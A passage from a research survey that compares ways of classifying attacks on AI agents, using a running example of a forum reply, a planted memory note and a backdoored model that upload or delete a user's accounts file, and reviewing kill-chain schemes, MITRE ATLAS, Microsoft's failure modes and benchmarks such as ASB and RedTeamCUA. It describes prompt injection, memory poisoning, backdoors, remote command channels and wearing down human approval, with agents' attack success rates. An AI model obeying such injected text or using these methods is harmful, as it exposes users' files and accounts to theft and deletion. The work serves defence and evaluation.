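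This arrangement helps defenders decide which attackers to worry about. Anyone with a forum account has resource control over the thread that the spreadsheet user's agent reads, and can try to steal or delete the accounts file. Far fewer people control the model or its training data, which the backdoor requires. But the arrangement classifies the forum reply and the planted memory the same way, since both need only resource control and both target a deployed model. They differ in when the attacker's text takes effect, which none of the four capabilities describes.

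The objectives are also less distinct than the drawing suggests. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a system misperform and produce output that serves the attacker. Almost any successful injection into an agent fits this definition, including one that uploads a private file. Their index also lists supply chain attacks alongside the four objectives, although that heading describes a route into the system.

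Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, run into the same difficulty with more dimensions. They classify attacks by delivery, by modality (plain text, meaning, or images and sound) and by how the attack spreads or persists, and they list five objectives separately. Persistence appears both as an objective and as a way of spreading. Their subtypes of direct delivery, such as claiming higher privileges or telling the model to ignore its instructions, are kinds of construction rather than delivery. Maloyan and Namiot call the dimensions "orthogonal but not independent", since poisoned tool descriptions, for example, usually work through meaning. They want to describe the components of an attack, so they accept that one attack may fall into several categories, but this makes attacks hard to count. They report 42 techniques in their abstract and 31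 in their list of contributions.

### When two attacks are the same attack

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) list 284 attacks on AI agents. They screened 186 papers, advisories and incident reports available by July 2026 and kept 98. Two people coded these independently, and a resolver settled their disagreements by checking the sources.

A count like this needs a rule for when two descriptions refer to the same attack. Truong-Le and colleagues separate two attacks if the cause or the part of the system under attack is materially different, or if a difference in the attacker's access, the delivery, the insertion point, the activation condition or an indispensable target makes the attack a different process. A different objective, wording, victim model or consequence isn't enough. The forum reply that requests an upload and the one that requests a deletion therefore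 count as one attack.

Under this rule, if a researcher tries one injection with 24 requests, as Liao and colleagues did, it counts as one attack rather than 24. Truong-Le and colleagues still record the goal, with separate entries for objective and impact, and one attack can have several of each. They also ignore differences in wording, so the six versions of the forum reply that Damianakis and Psounis would put in six classes would probably count as one attack.

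Each attack receives one primary class based on its decisive cause. The source counts add up to more than 98 because some sources describe attacks from several classes.

| Class | Decisive cause | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | Manipulation of a tool's description or interface | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The model treats data as instructions | 57 | 38 |
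| Agent skills and supply chain | A compromised reusable component | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | Poisoned stored or retrieved content | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | Exploiting the agent's ability to execute actions or code | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | Planted behaviour that a trigger switches on | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | Interaction or spread between agents | 18 | 12 |
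| Goal, task and planning manipulation | Interference with how the agent sets goals and divides up tasks | 11 | 4 |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools, and a skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can load.

Truong-Le and colleagues then record where the attacker's content enters the system and what makes it take effect. In the most common pair, with 33 attacks, the content enters through a tool's description and takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. The next, with 28, is outside content that takes effect as soon as the agent processes it, and the forum reply belongs to this group. In 22 attacks, the content arrives in a skill package and takes effect when code from the package runs or is built, and in 18 it arrives in a tool's output and takes effect at once. Another 16 use messages that spread from agent to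 agent, and 14 use text in the prompt that takes effect at once. In 13, the content enters through the model's weights, an adapter (a small add-on to the weights) or a template, and takes effect only when triggered. In 11, it arrives in a skill package and takes effect when the package is installed, loaded or updated, and in 10 it is written to memory and takes effect when the agent recalls it.

A tester can use this list with little change. A tester who plants a text, watches the agent's next few actions and then resets the machine would have a fair chance of catching the attacks that act at once, but would miss the memory note, which does nothing until the following week. Some other schemes classify attacks mainly by stage for much the same reason.

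### The running example in a table

The three ways of attacking the spreadsheet user, set against two goals, give six combinations.

| Method | Insertion, then activation | Goal: send out the accounts file | Goal: delete the accounts file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reply | Today's thread, then as the agent reads it | The reply requests an upload | The reply requests a deletion |
| Memory note | Last week's page, then when the agent loads the note | The note makes uploading part of price updates | The note makes deletion part of price updates |
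| Backdoored model | The model's weights, then when the trigger phrase appears | The attacker trained the model to upload | The attacker trained the model to delete |

A red team that tests all six attacks can report six, or two if it counts goals. Truong-Le and colleagues would count three, one for each row, and class them as prompt injection, memory poisoning and backdoors. In Vassilev and colleagues' scheme, the forum reply and the memory note need the same capability. Damianakis and Psounis might well give those two the same construction, and they would have no label for the backdoor. None of these counts is wrong, but saying that a team "tested six attacks" means very little without the counting rule.

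Moving along a row, from one goal to another, is also easier for some methods than for others. An attacker can change the goal of the forum reply by editing a sentence, but changing the goal of the memory note requires getting a new note saved. The attacker may have to retrain the backdoored model, unless it already obeys whatever follows the trigger. The person filling in the table can record method and goal separately, but an attacker's choice of method can still limit the choice of goal.

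### Whether coders can apply the labels

Truong-Le and colleagues' two coders agreed on an attack's primary class in 78.62% of the cases that could be compared. The corresponding kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable agreement given that there were eight classes and the boundaries between them are unclear.

However, only 159 cases could be compared. One coder found 280 attacks and the other found 251. Between them they used 367 identifiers, of which they shared only 164. If 78.62% of the 159 pairs matched, the coders recorded the same attack and gave it the same class 125 times, about a third of all the identifiers. That fraction may slightly understate their agreement, since one coder could have split an attack that the other recorded whole. But the total of 284 depends on the rule for splitting attacks, which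 Truong-Le and colleagues say their agreement figures don't measure.

Truong-Le and colleagues say that instructions in web pages, emails and documents may all be the same attack, but also that delivering an attack differently can make it a different attack if the delivery defines a different process. One careful coder could therefore count the forum reply and a poisoned email as one attack, while another could count them as two.

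They also report no agreement figures for objective, insertion point or activation condition. The case for recording several dimensions depends on whether people can do so consistently, but the reported agreement covers only the primary class, the part most like an ordinary one-dimensional taxonomy.

One of their worked examples shows why separate dimensions are useful. In it, a backdoored agent misbehaves while using a tool. One coder classified this as a tool attack because the harm appears during tool use, and the other classified it as a backdoor. The resolver chose the backdoor because the tool's interface had not been manipulated and was only where the trigger took effect. The coders disagreed partly about which of two true facts should decide the class, and a scheme with a separate entry for activation can record both.

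### Classes that name a target, and patterns that follow from definitions

The class for computer-use and coding agents fits poorly among the causes because its name describes a kind of victim, although Truong-Le and colleagues reserve it for attacks that exploit the agent's ability to execute things. The forum reply attacks a computer use agent but belongs under prompt injection, because the agent fails by treating data as instructions. A reader who looked only at the 24 attacks the table lists for computer use agents would miss most of the attacks in this running example. If the reply made the agent run a command in a terminal, a coder could justify either class. The supply chain class has a similar problem, since Truong-Le and colleagues describe supply chains as delivery channels.

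Some of their patterns are also true by definition. All 19 backdoor attacks activate on a trigger, and all 18 multi-agent attacks spread between agents, but an attack without a trigger would not have been classed as a backdoor. Truong-Le and colleagues concede this. Of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, 31 activate on recall, which is also unsurprising because the class requires poisoned stored or retrieved content.

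The insertion points are more informative, because the definitions don't fix them. Only 13 attacks in the collection are both inserted through the model's weights, an adapter or a template and activated by a trigger. At least six of the 19 backdoors must therefore have entered some other way, and Truong-Le and colleagues mention skills, workflows and tools as possibilities. A red team that checked only the model for backdoors would miss these.

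The class counts need more caution. Tool attacks outnumber prompt injections by 70 to 57, but almost twice as many sources describe prompt injections as tool attacks. A paper that lists many variants of tool poisoning raises the tool-attack count without making such attacks more common. The counts also depend on the search. Truong-Le and colleagues' query for skills and supply chains found 50 candidate sources, while their query for computer-use, browser and coding agents found eight. They also count attacks seen in the wild together with attacks that people have only described or tried in a sandbox. They acknowledge that the figures reflect what researchers have written about, and that a company can't use them to determine which attack it is most likely to face.

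### What happens to the goal when defences are rated

Truong-Le and colleagues also collected 452 safeguards and 660 links between a safeguard and a particular attack. They accepted a link only if a source stated it or tested it, because a defence against one attack in a class may fail against another. For 382 of the links, nobody had tested the safeguard against the attack. They rated the protection as strong in 32 of the other 278, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

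More than half of the safeguards, 247, are meant to prevent an attack, and 141 are meant to detect one. Another 48 contain the damage, for instance by restricting the agent's permissions. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and two help with recovery afterwards, for example by keeping records for an investigation. This gap matters for the spreadsheet user because taking down the page that planted the memory note would leave the note in place, and the agent would keep following it until someone found and removed it.

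The ratings are harder to use than the counts, partly because the coders agreed on what a safeguard directly protects in only 40.91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.37. Truong-Le and colleagues also give each pair of attack and safeguard a single rating, and under their rule about objectives, they treat the upload and the deletion as one attack. A block on outgoing transfers helps only against the upload, but it would presumably receive one rating, perhaps "partial", for both. A defender choosing between that block and a backup of the file would need a separate rating for each goal.

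## The case for classifying by stage and point of failure

The spreadsheet user's agent sends off the accounts file a week after it summarises the planted page. Someone could have stopped the attack at several points. A filter could have removed the instruction from the page. The agent could have asked the user before it saved the note, or deleted its notes after a few days. The program that carries out the agent's clicks could have refused the upload. A record that reads "memory poisoning, theft of a file" is correct but omits these points, so people who decide where to put defences often prefer to classify attacks by stage, or by the part of the system that failed.

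Suppose an attack needs n steps, and p_i is the chance that step i succeeds once the earlier ones have. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n.

If an attack requires four steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 41% of the time. A defence that halves the chance of success at any one step lowers this to about 20%. A developer who can't stop a model from obeying injected text can therefore reduce the attack's success rate just as much by defending a later step. But a defence at one step is useless against an attack that doesn't need that step.

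### The promptware kill chain

Lockheed Martin published a "cyber kill chain" for ordinary network intrusions in 2011. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to language models. Promptware is their term for text, images or audio that make a model carry out malicious actions with the permissions of the application around it. They criticise most research on defences for focusing on how the attacker gets in and how the model's restrictions fail. They prefer to assume that some attackers will get in, and to defend all seven stages of the chain.

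Initial access starts when the attacker plants the text and ends when the text enters the model's context. Privilege escalation means getting the model to do something that it can do but that its training or its developer's instructions forbid. Brodt and colleagues equate this stage with jailbreaking, though they concede that an attacker can skip it when the model would carry out the request anyway. For example, a model will often upload a file without being jailbroken.

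Reconnaissance comes after entry in a prompt injection attack, rather than before it as in an ordinary intrusion. The injected text gets the model to check which files, tools and memory it can reach, and to choose its next move accordingly. An attacker who already knows the target can skip this step.

Persistence means that the attacker's instructions survive beyond a single run of the model. It is weaker when the instructions sit in an email or document until the application happens to retrieve them, and stronger when they sit in long-term memory, which the application loads every time. The note planted in the spreadsheet user's agent is the stronger kind.

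Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions to a compromised agent. It requires persistence and an application that fetches content from the internet. In October 2024, Rehberger demonstrated it by planting a memory that made ChatGPT keep checking GitHub for new commands. In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users. The Morris II worm, demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants copy the injected text into the messages they sent. The last stage, actions on objective, is the theft, deletion or payment that the attacker wanted.

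Brodt and colleagues scored 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In their stage-by-stage table, 22 went through at least four stages, including nine that went through five, and none went through more than five. They give the count with at least four stages as at least 21 in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction; the latter figure matches the count for 2025 and 2026 alone. None of the three incidents from 2023 had more than three stages, and they conclude that attacks have grown longer. That is plausible, but they chose prominent cases, and applications gained memory and tools in those years, so an attacker in 2023 had fewer stages available.

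The count also depends on how the stages are defined. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as having persistence because the malicious email stayed in a mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, but that could equally be called delivery. Nine incidents have persistence only in this weaker sense. If it is excluded, the number of incidents with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17.

Only one of the 36 incidents includes reconnaissance, and only two include command and control within the model's own context. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages, and that the chain is "not a rigid taxonomy". It can still be used to find stages that lack defenses. They reviewed published mitigations and found three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. The number of stages is a poor measure of severity, though,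 because a two-stage attack that deletes the only copy of a user's accounts is worse than a five-stage attack that sends some spam.

### Why persistence is both a goal and a method

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Both catalogues separate tactics from techniques. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, and a technique is how the attacker carries it out. For example, persistence is a tactic, which MITRE defines as trying to keep a foothold through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

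Several techniques serve that tactic. An attacker can alter the memory or conversation that an agent reads (MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*) or tamper with a tool the agent already uses (MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*).

A tactic resembles a goal, but it is only what the attacker wants at that moment, and hardly anyone wants persistence for its own sake. Last week, the attacker used an injection on a web page to get a note into the agent's memory. Today the attacker is using that note to get the accounts file out, so last week's goal has become the method. If the attacker then uses the account details for fraud, the theft was a method too.

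This explains why the earlier list of adversary goals from Jones and colleagues was hard to sort. Poisoning an agent's memory is a goal in the session where it happens and a method in every later one. A red team that counts a saved note as a success has measured the success rate of persistence, and the rate of theft could be much lower.

Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to advertise themselves. When a user clicked, the companies tried to plant a memory telling the user's assistant to trust them or recommend them first. Microsoft tagged the practice with two ATLAS techniques, one for context poisoning and one for prompt injection, but neither tag shows that the goal was commercial.

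ATLAS is more useful for showing how techniques follow one another. In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, released in January, that can act on a user's machine without continuous supervision. In one of its four cases, researchers at HiddenLayer built a web page whose injected text made the agent run a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, which let the attacker issue further commands from a remote server. A defender can interrupt this sequence in several places, and MITRE lists different mitigations for each tactic. It suggests hardening the memory and separating the agent's components to counter persistence. For exfiltration, it suggests human approval and limits on which tools the agent may call after reading untrusted data.

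MITRE also combined the attack paths from its investigations into one graph. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the team used it to find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. The common ones were prompt injection, calling the agent's tools and changing its configuration. Four cases are a weak basis for setting priorities. Tool calls were also bound to be common, because it's hard to see how anyone could attack an agent's user without the agent calling a tool.

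Two schemes that classify by stage can also put the same act at different stages. MITRE's OpenClaw table lists prompt injection under execution, while Brodt and colleagues list it under initial access. ATLAS also keeps growing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and a move to monthly releases. A red team that had tried every technique in one edition could have gaps in its coverage when the next came out.

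ATLAS does record how mature each technique is, distinguishing attacks that have only been demonstrated from those seen in the wild. The OpenClaw table lists data theft through an agent's tools as seen in the wild, and data destruction through them as only demonstrated.

### What a single session would show

The table applies the seven stages of the kill chain to two of the attacks on the spreadsheet user. The last column assumes that the tester wipes the machine after a single task. The table omits the backdoored model because promptware is by definition an input.

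| Stage | Forum reply | Memory note | Does a one-session test observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The agent scrolls to the reply | The agent opens the planted page | Yes, for both |
| Privilege escalation | Skipped if the agent may upload files anyway | Skipped for the same reason | Nothing to observe |
| Reconnaissance | Skipped, since the reply names the file | Skipped, since the note names the file | Nothing to observe |
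| Persistence | Not needed | The agent saves the note | Only if the tester inspects the memory |
| Command and control | Not used | Not used | Nothing to observe |
| Lateral movement | Debatable | Debatable | Only for the forum reply |
| Actions on objective | The agent uploads the file | The agent uploads the file a week later | Only for the forum reply |

The tester would record the memory attack as a failure, although the attacker had achieved everything they needed in that session. A tester who started with the note already in memory would see the upload but wouldn't learn whether an agent would save such a note. Some of the tests in b3, the benchmark of frozen steps from Bazinska and colleagues, have this limitation. Running both sessions would solve the problem but take more time.

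Whether this attack includes lateral movement is debatable. Brodt and colleagues count an agent triggering other applications on the same device as lateral movement, and this agent has to go from the browser to the file manager to upload the file. But moving between applications is a computer use agent's ordinary work, so under that definition nearly every attack on one would include the stage. Their scoring also looks uneven, because they list two attacks on Claude's computer use that began with a visit to a web page and ended with the attacker's code running, but record lateral movement for only one.

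### Risks located in the agent's components

To find the point of failure in an agent's design, Jones and colleagues drew a typical agent as a set of inputs and components and marked where each of seven risks originates. The risks are deceptive interfaces, execution of the attacker's code, exposure of the model's reasoning, bypassing of human approval, indirect prompt injection, confusion between the agent's actions and the user's, and harmful content.

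Classifying attacks by stage and point of failure can catch those that involve no injected text. In one test, Jones and colleagues asked OpenAI's Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page had one visible button, labelled as the way into the blog, and an invisible form from another site in exactly the same place. Operator's click set off a simulated payment. Nobody had injected an instruction and the agent did what the user asked, so a taxonomy of injected text has no category for this attack.

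Jones and colleagues traced the failure to two weaknesses. The agent planned from a still image without checking that the button would do what its label indicated, and the site receiving the payment could not distinguish the agent's click from the user's. The agent can address the first weakness by verifying an element just before clicking it, and the site can address the second by requiring a fresh login before any payment. Jones and colleagues disclosed the flaws to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations.

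In another test, a forum post disguised as a helpful tip led Operator to install a browser-based text editor. The editor gave the agent access to local files, and the agent then wrote files that caused the attacker's code to run inside its container. This is good evidence for studying the sequence, since each action looked harmless by itself and a monitor that judged actions one at a time would probably have missed the attack.

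The seven risks are less convincing as a set of categories because they mix different stages of an attack. Indirect injection is a cause, running the attacker's code is a consequence, and bypassing approval is a safeguard failing in between. Jones and colleagues count the forum attack under all three of these risks. They count the payment attack under four, including indirect injection, even though the page contained no instruction that conflicted with the user's. The overlap is deliberate, since they present this as a mapping of evidence to risks, and it does no harm to a designer who wants to know which components to repair. But an evaluator who added up the ticks would count three attacks as eight.

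### Microsoft's failure modes, before and after a year of red-teaming

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of failure modes for agents in general. It relied on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across the company and some early experience. Some of the failure modes were new to agents, such as impersonating an agent or manipulating the flow of work between agents. The rest were older problems that agents make worse, including memory poisoning, injection through outside content and bypassing human approval.

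Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes some of the seven failure modes added in the June 2026 revision to outside events. The entry on abuse of plugins and the tool protocol MCP followed the publication of 99 vulnerabilities in MCP software during 2025. The entry on supply chain compromise followed the discovery of malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace, and it includes components that contain harmful instructions in plain language but no harmful code. Visual attacks on computer use agents became a category because these agents had moved from research into products. Such attacks include text too small for people to read and interface elements placed outside the visible part of the screen. An entry on trust between agents covers a compromised agent that claims permissions it doesn't have.

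The remaining additions are goal hijacking, contamination of a session's context and disclosure of the agent's capabilities. The red team had found that data introduced early in a session could bias later steps without triggering a safety control at any of them. It had also found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, often just by asking it.

The kill chain study found only one case of reconnaissance among 36 incidents, which seems at odds with how useful such information is. This is probably because Brodt and colleagues count only reconnaissance that the injected text carries out during the attack. If a red team questioned an agent the day before attacking it, the scoring would not count the questioning, even though it is also reconnaissance.

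The failure that Microsoft's red teamers exploited most consistently, the bypassing of human approval, was already in the 2025 list. They wore users down with requests and escalated in increments so small that no single step clearly called for review. In some engagements, an outside input led to theft or lateral movement with no human action after the user had started the agent. Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words, such as "very high", so readers can't tell how much more common one failure was than another. The small increments also complicate the case for classifying by stage. If no single step looked wrong, there was no obvious point at which someone should have stopped the attack, so a defender has to judge the whole session.

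Microsoft added goal hijacking because the first version hadn't clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker redirects it to do. The new list still mixes the two. Goal hijacking is a result, a visual attack is a form of delivery, and MCP abuse is named for a component. If an attacker publishes a tool whose description covertly redirects the agent, a red team could file the attack under supply chain compromise, MCP abuse and goal hijacking.

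Microsoft answers that the taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each entry, a developer should ask whether the failure can happen in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. Overlap between entries matters little for that purpose. But Microsoft also tells red teams to add the seven entries to their coverage matrix and treat them as mandatory. This encourages teams to count entries, and a team could mark three as covered after a single attack.

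### When there are few stages to defend

Schemes based on stages or failures seldom explain why the model complied. In the column for privilege escalation, Brodt and colleagues label 12 of their 36 incidents only as "control bypass". Damianakis and Psounis would expect the memory note to follow a familiar pattern. If the note and the forum reply both work because they present the upload as a routine rule, the same training might protect the agent from both, but readers couldn't see that from the table of stages.

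Brodt and colleagues can answer that they assume initial access will sometimes succeed, so the urgent question is what the attacker can do next. This is persuasive for the memory note, since a developer can require approval before the agent saves anything and again before it uploads. The forum reply offers far fewer places to intervene, because its only certain stages are the agent reading the text and uploading the file. If the user's work involves uploading files all day, blocking uploads is impractical, and people will soon approve requests without looking. The defence then depends largely on whether the model obeys the reply, a question that classifying by stage leaves open.

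## Whether the goal changes how well a method works

Whether a model follows the instructions in the forum reply may depend partly on the requested action. Changing the request from an upload to a deletion might make the attack work far less often, or far more often.

A red team has to test more combinations if the goal changes how well a method works. Suppose a team has three methods and 24 goals. If method and goal affect success independently, the team can try one method with all 24 goals and each of the other two with a single goal, then estimate the rest from those 26 tests. If some goals work well only with certain methods, it has to test all 72 combinations.

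### Several methods, one kind of goal

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare methods side by side. It tested direct injection, indirect injection, memory poisoning, a planted backdoor and several mixtures against 13 models. The agents called tools instead of operating a screen. The ten agents had different jobs, such as financial analysis or system administration, and the attackers had 400 tasks and 400 attack tools. All the tools were simulated and returned a fixed output, so the attacks did no real harm.

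ASB describes every method with one formula. The model receives a system prompt p, the user's request q, the observations O from earlier steps, a list of tools T, and some memories E(D) retrieved from a database D. The attacker wants the agent to take a particular action a_m, and so tries to maximise

Pr[ Agent(LLM(p, q, O, T, E(D))) = a_m ].

The methods differ in which inputs they change. Direct injection adds text to q, indirect injection adds text to O, and memory poisoning adds entries to D. The backdoor adds poisoned examples to p and a trigger phrase to q. In every case the attacker also adds a tool to T, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls it. The notation separates goal from method because the goal appears only in a_m, but the probability that an attack succeeds may still depend on the combination of the two.

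The table gives the success rates as shares of attack tasks, for all 13 models together and for three of them.

| Method | All models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 72.7% | 98.4% | 60.4% | 90.8% |
| Indirect injection | 27.6% | 55.1% | 62.5% | 59.7% |
| Memory poisoning | 7.9% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| Planted backdoor | 42.1% | 8.3% | 100.0% | 17.5% |
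| Direct, indirect and memory together | 84.3% | 99.8% | 89.3% | 94.5% |

The ranking of the methods changes with the model. The backdoor was the most effective single method against GPT-4o and the least effective against the other two models in the table. The ranking also doesn't show which method is most dangerous, because a direct attack requires writing into the user's own request, which few real attackers can do.

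In tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, adding indirect injection and memory poisoning to direct injection raised the success rate by about 6 points, from 78.4%, when the wording was the same. They report a gain of 11.6 points because they averaged direct injection over five wordings but tested the mixture with only one, which combines several tricks. Mixing indirect injection with memory poisoning did worse (23.8%) than indirect injection alone.

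The choice of wording also mattered more for some routes than others. Depending on the wording, the success rate of direct injection ranged from 68.7% to 78.4%, a difference of nearly 10 points. The difference was less than 1.5 points for indirect injection and less than one point for memory poisoning. So even two parts of the method, construction (the wording) and delivery (the route), don't act independently in these results. A red team that chose its wording by testing direct injections would have learned little about which wording to put in a tool's output.

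ASB is less informative about goals because the agent reaches each of them in much the same way, by calling the attacker's tool. Deleting a customer database takes no more skill than exporting one. The attacks are unusually easy to carry out because the agent only has to call that tool. An agent built on the model Mixtral-8x7B carried out 19% of the attacks, whose text named the tool to use, but completed none of its ordinary tasks, which required it to pick all the right tools.

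### A desktop joined to three web platforms

RedTeamCUA, the test suite from Liao and colleagues, varies the goal much more, and its agents operate a real screen. Its sandbox combines an Ubuntu virtual machine from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, with replica websites in isolated containers: the file-sharing service OwnCloud, a forum modelled on Reddit, and RocketChat, a chat service similar to Slack. The agent opens these sites in the virtual machine's browser, so an attack can arrive through a web page and cause damage on the desktop without putting any real person at risk. Scripts write the injected text directly into the sites' databases, and the testers can restore the machine from a snapshot.

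The benchmark pairs each of nine user tasks with each of 24 attacker goals. In each task, the user wants to install software, change a system setting or set up a project, and asks the agent to follow advice it finds online. The user's instruction can be general or specific, and the attacker's request can be in plain language or in code, so each of the 216 pairs has four versions, making 864 examples in total.

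Some goals require much more work than others. An agent can meet many of the integrity goals with one command, such as deleting a directory of security settings. Availability goals range from stopping a service to filling the disk with 10,000 files. For a confidentiality goal, the agent has to find a file, extract its contents and send them out through a website, by sending a chat message on RocketChat, uploading to shared storage on OwnCloud, or writing a public post on the forum.

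In the main tests, the agent starts at the injected text, so the attempt rate measures how often it pursues the attacker's request, whether or not it can finish.

### Attempts and completions, by goal

The table averages the published rates over the three platforms. The first figure in each cell is the share of examples in which the agent attempted the attacker's goal, and the second is the share in which the attack succeeded.

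| Agent | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% / 10% | 96% / 92% | 89% / 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use version | 74% / 4% | 75% / 49% | 73% / 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use version | 62% / 9% | 65% / 58% | 65% / 38% |
| Operator, if the user approves everything | 48% / 7% | 46% / 41% | 54% / 30% |
| Operator, if the user refuses | 12% / 1% | 14% / 10% | 16% / 7% |

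The attempt rates suggest that agents are not much better at protecting private files than at keeping data intact, even though attacks on confidentiality succeed far less often than attacks on integrity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted all three kinds of goal about equally often, but attacks on integrity succeeded about twelve times as often as attacks on confidentiality. No agent completed a confidentiality attack on OwnCloud or the forum, although GPT-4o attempted 88% of those on the forum.

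The success rate is roughly the attempt rate multiplied by the share of attempts that the agent completes. GPT-4o completes about 11% of the confidentiality attacks it attempts, 58% of the availability attacks and 96% of the integrity attacks. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to the number and difficulty of the steps, and they warn that theft will become practical as agents improve. Their explanation seems right for most of the gap, but an agent may also notice what it is doing partway through an attack and stop. Longer attacks give it more chances to notice, which could account for some of the difference.

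The order of the goals also differed between platforms, which the averages don't show. On OwnCloud, the computer use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 50% of the confidentiality attacks, 64% of the integrity attacks and 72% of the availability attacks. On RocketChat the order was reversed, at 82%, 73% and 69%. For Operator with an inattentive user, theft was likewise the least attempted goal on OwnCloud and the most attempted on RocketChat. A team that tested theft only on OwnCloud and deletion only on RocketChat would have misjudged how the goal affected both agents.

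Liao and colleagues give two possible reasons. Agents may trust a message sent directly to the user more than a stranger's comment, and people normally use a chat service to send information. The second reason can more easily explain why theft rose most, because greater trust should raise the attempt rate for every goal. But the platforms also change the goal a little, because sending a file by chat is a different and easier action than uploading it to shared storage.

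### Newer models on the same tasks

Liao and colleagues later tested newer agents on 50 of the examples, starting from the beginning of each task. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 38 of 46 usable runs (83%) against Claude Opus 4.5. Both agents got lost less often than older ones, which left them more exposed to the attacks. Opus 4.5 recognised the injection in only three runs, while Opus 4.6 recognised it in 25 of 50.

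We can probably infer little about theft from these rates. The 50 examples are those that had succeeded most often across the earlier agents, and theft had hardly ever succeeded, so the selection is likely to favour goals that need few steps. The results for defences probably have the same limitation, because Liao and colleagues tested them on the same examples. The better of two add-on detectors caught at most 30% of the injections, and a system prompt that told agents to watch for injections left success rates near 50%.

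*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, August 2026) reports RedTeamCUA scores for four more recent models, including the teams' own new agent. It also reports how often each agent completed the user's task while under attack.

| Model | Attack success, overall | OwnCloud | Forum | RocketChat | User's task completed on RocketChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 36.6% | 50.3% | 34.7% | 24.7% | 28.8% |
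| Qwen-CUA | 16.4% | 27.1% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.6% | 37.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 48.3% |

Attacks worked best on RocketChat in the original study, but with newer models they succeed least often there. The newer models may have learned to distrust chat messages, or they may have trouble using RocketChat. They completed less than half of the users' own tasks on it, compared with about 90% or more on the other two platforms, and the Qwen Team warns that execution failures can lower the attack success rate there. Without an attempt rate, it is hard to tell these two explanations apart.

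Claude Opus 4.8 completed 80.7% of the users' tasks overall, so clumsiness can't explain its 0.7% attack success rate, which is strong evidence that it resists these particular attacks. But nearly all of the attacks use one template that had been public for over a year, and an adaptive method such as SIR, which also attacks RedTeamCUA's tasks, might do better. The Qwen Team breaks down its main results by platform rather than by goal, so we can't tell from them whether the improvement was larger for some goals than for others. Comparing these results with the original scores is also risky, because the starting point alone can greatly change the success rate on this benchmark.

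RedTeamCUA tests only text that an ordinary user of a site could type. VPI-Bench covers a different delivery method, visual injection, with 306 cases in which the attacker's instruction is part of the rendered page the agent sees. Comparing the two benchmarks' success rates would not isolate the effect of delivery if the goals and the user's tasks also differed. To isolate it, a team would have to give one agent the same request twice, once as a typed comment and once as part of the page's visual design.

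### Goals that look like part of the job

Most of RedTeamCUA's goals are plainly harmful, and some would not benefit the attacker. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Invisible Ink Threats* that a real attacker would more often want something modest, such as a download, a subscription or a star on a code repository. These actions resemble what an agent does anyway, so neither the model nor the user has much reason to object. In August 2026 they published II-Bench, a set of 444 examples that uses the same three platforms as RedTeamCUA and nearly the same template for the injected text.

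The goals fall into three groups. In the Post group, the agent opens a page, stars a repository or subscribes to a post. In the Send group, it reads a local file, which may be anything from an ordinary document to a list of login keys, and publishes the contents. In the Download group, it installs an irrelevant package from an official source or an untrusted one from the attacker. The user asks, in loose or specific terms, for something like a software installation, and the attacker's text presents the extra action as a requirement. Publishing login keys could give an attacker lasting access to the machine, so not all these goals are low in harm.

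Zhang, Zhang and Zhang count an attack as successful if the agent shows an intention to carry it out, so their attack success rate is closer to RedTeamCUA's attempt rate. They start the agent at the injected text and stop it after ten steps, which they consider enough to see whether it follows the instruction.

When the user's instructions were loose, the rate ranged from 51.8% for GPT-5.1 to 90.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 75.2%. Specific instructions lowered the rate by 15 to 30 points for all seven models. An agent that has been given a procedure has less reason to look to the page for guidance.

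The benefit of specific instructions depended on both the goal and the platform. The table shows the seven models' average rates for two groups of goals.

| Goal | Forum, loose | Forum, specific | RocketChat, loose | RocketChat, specific |
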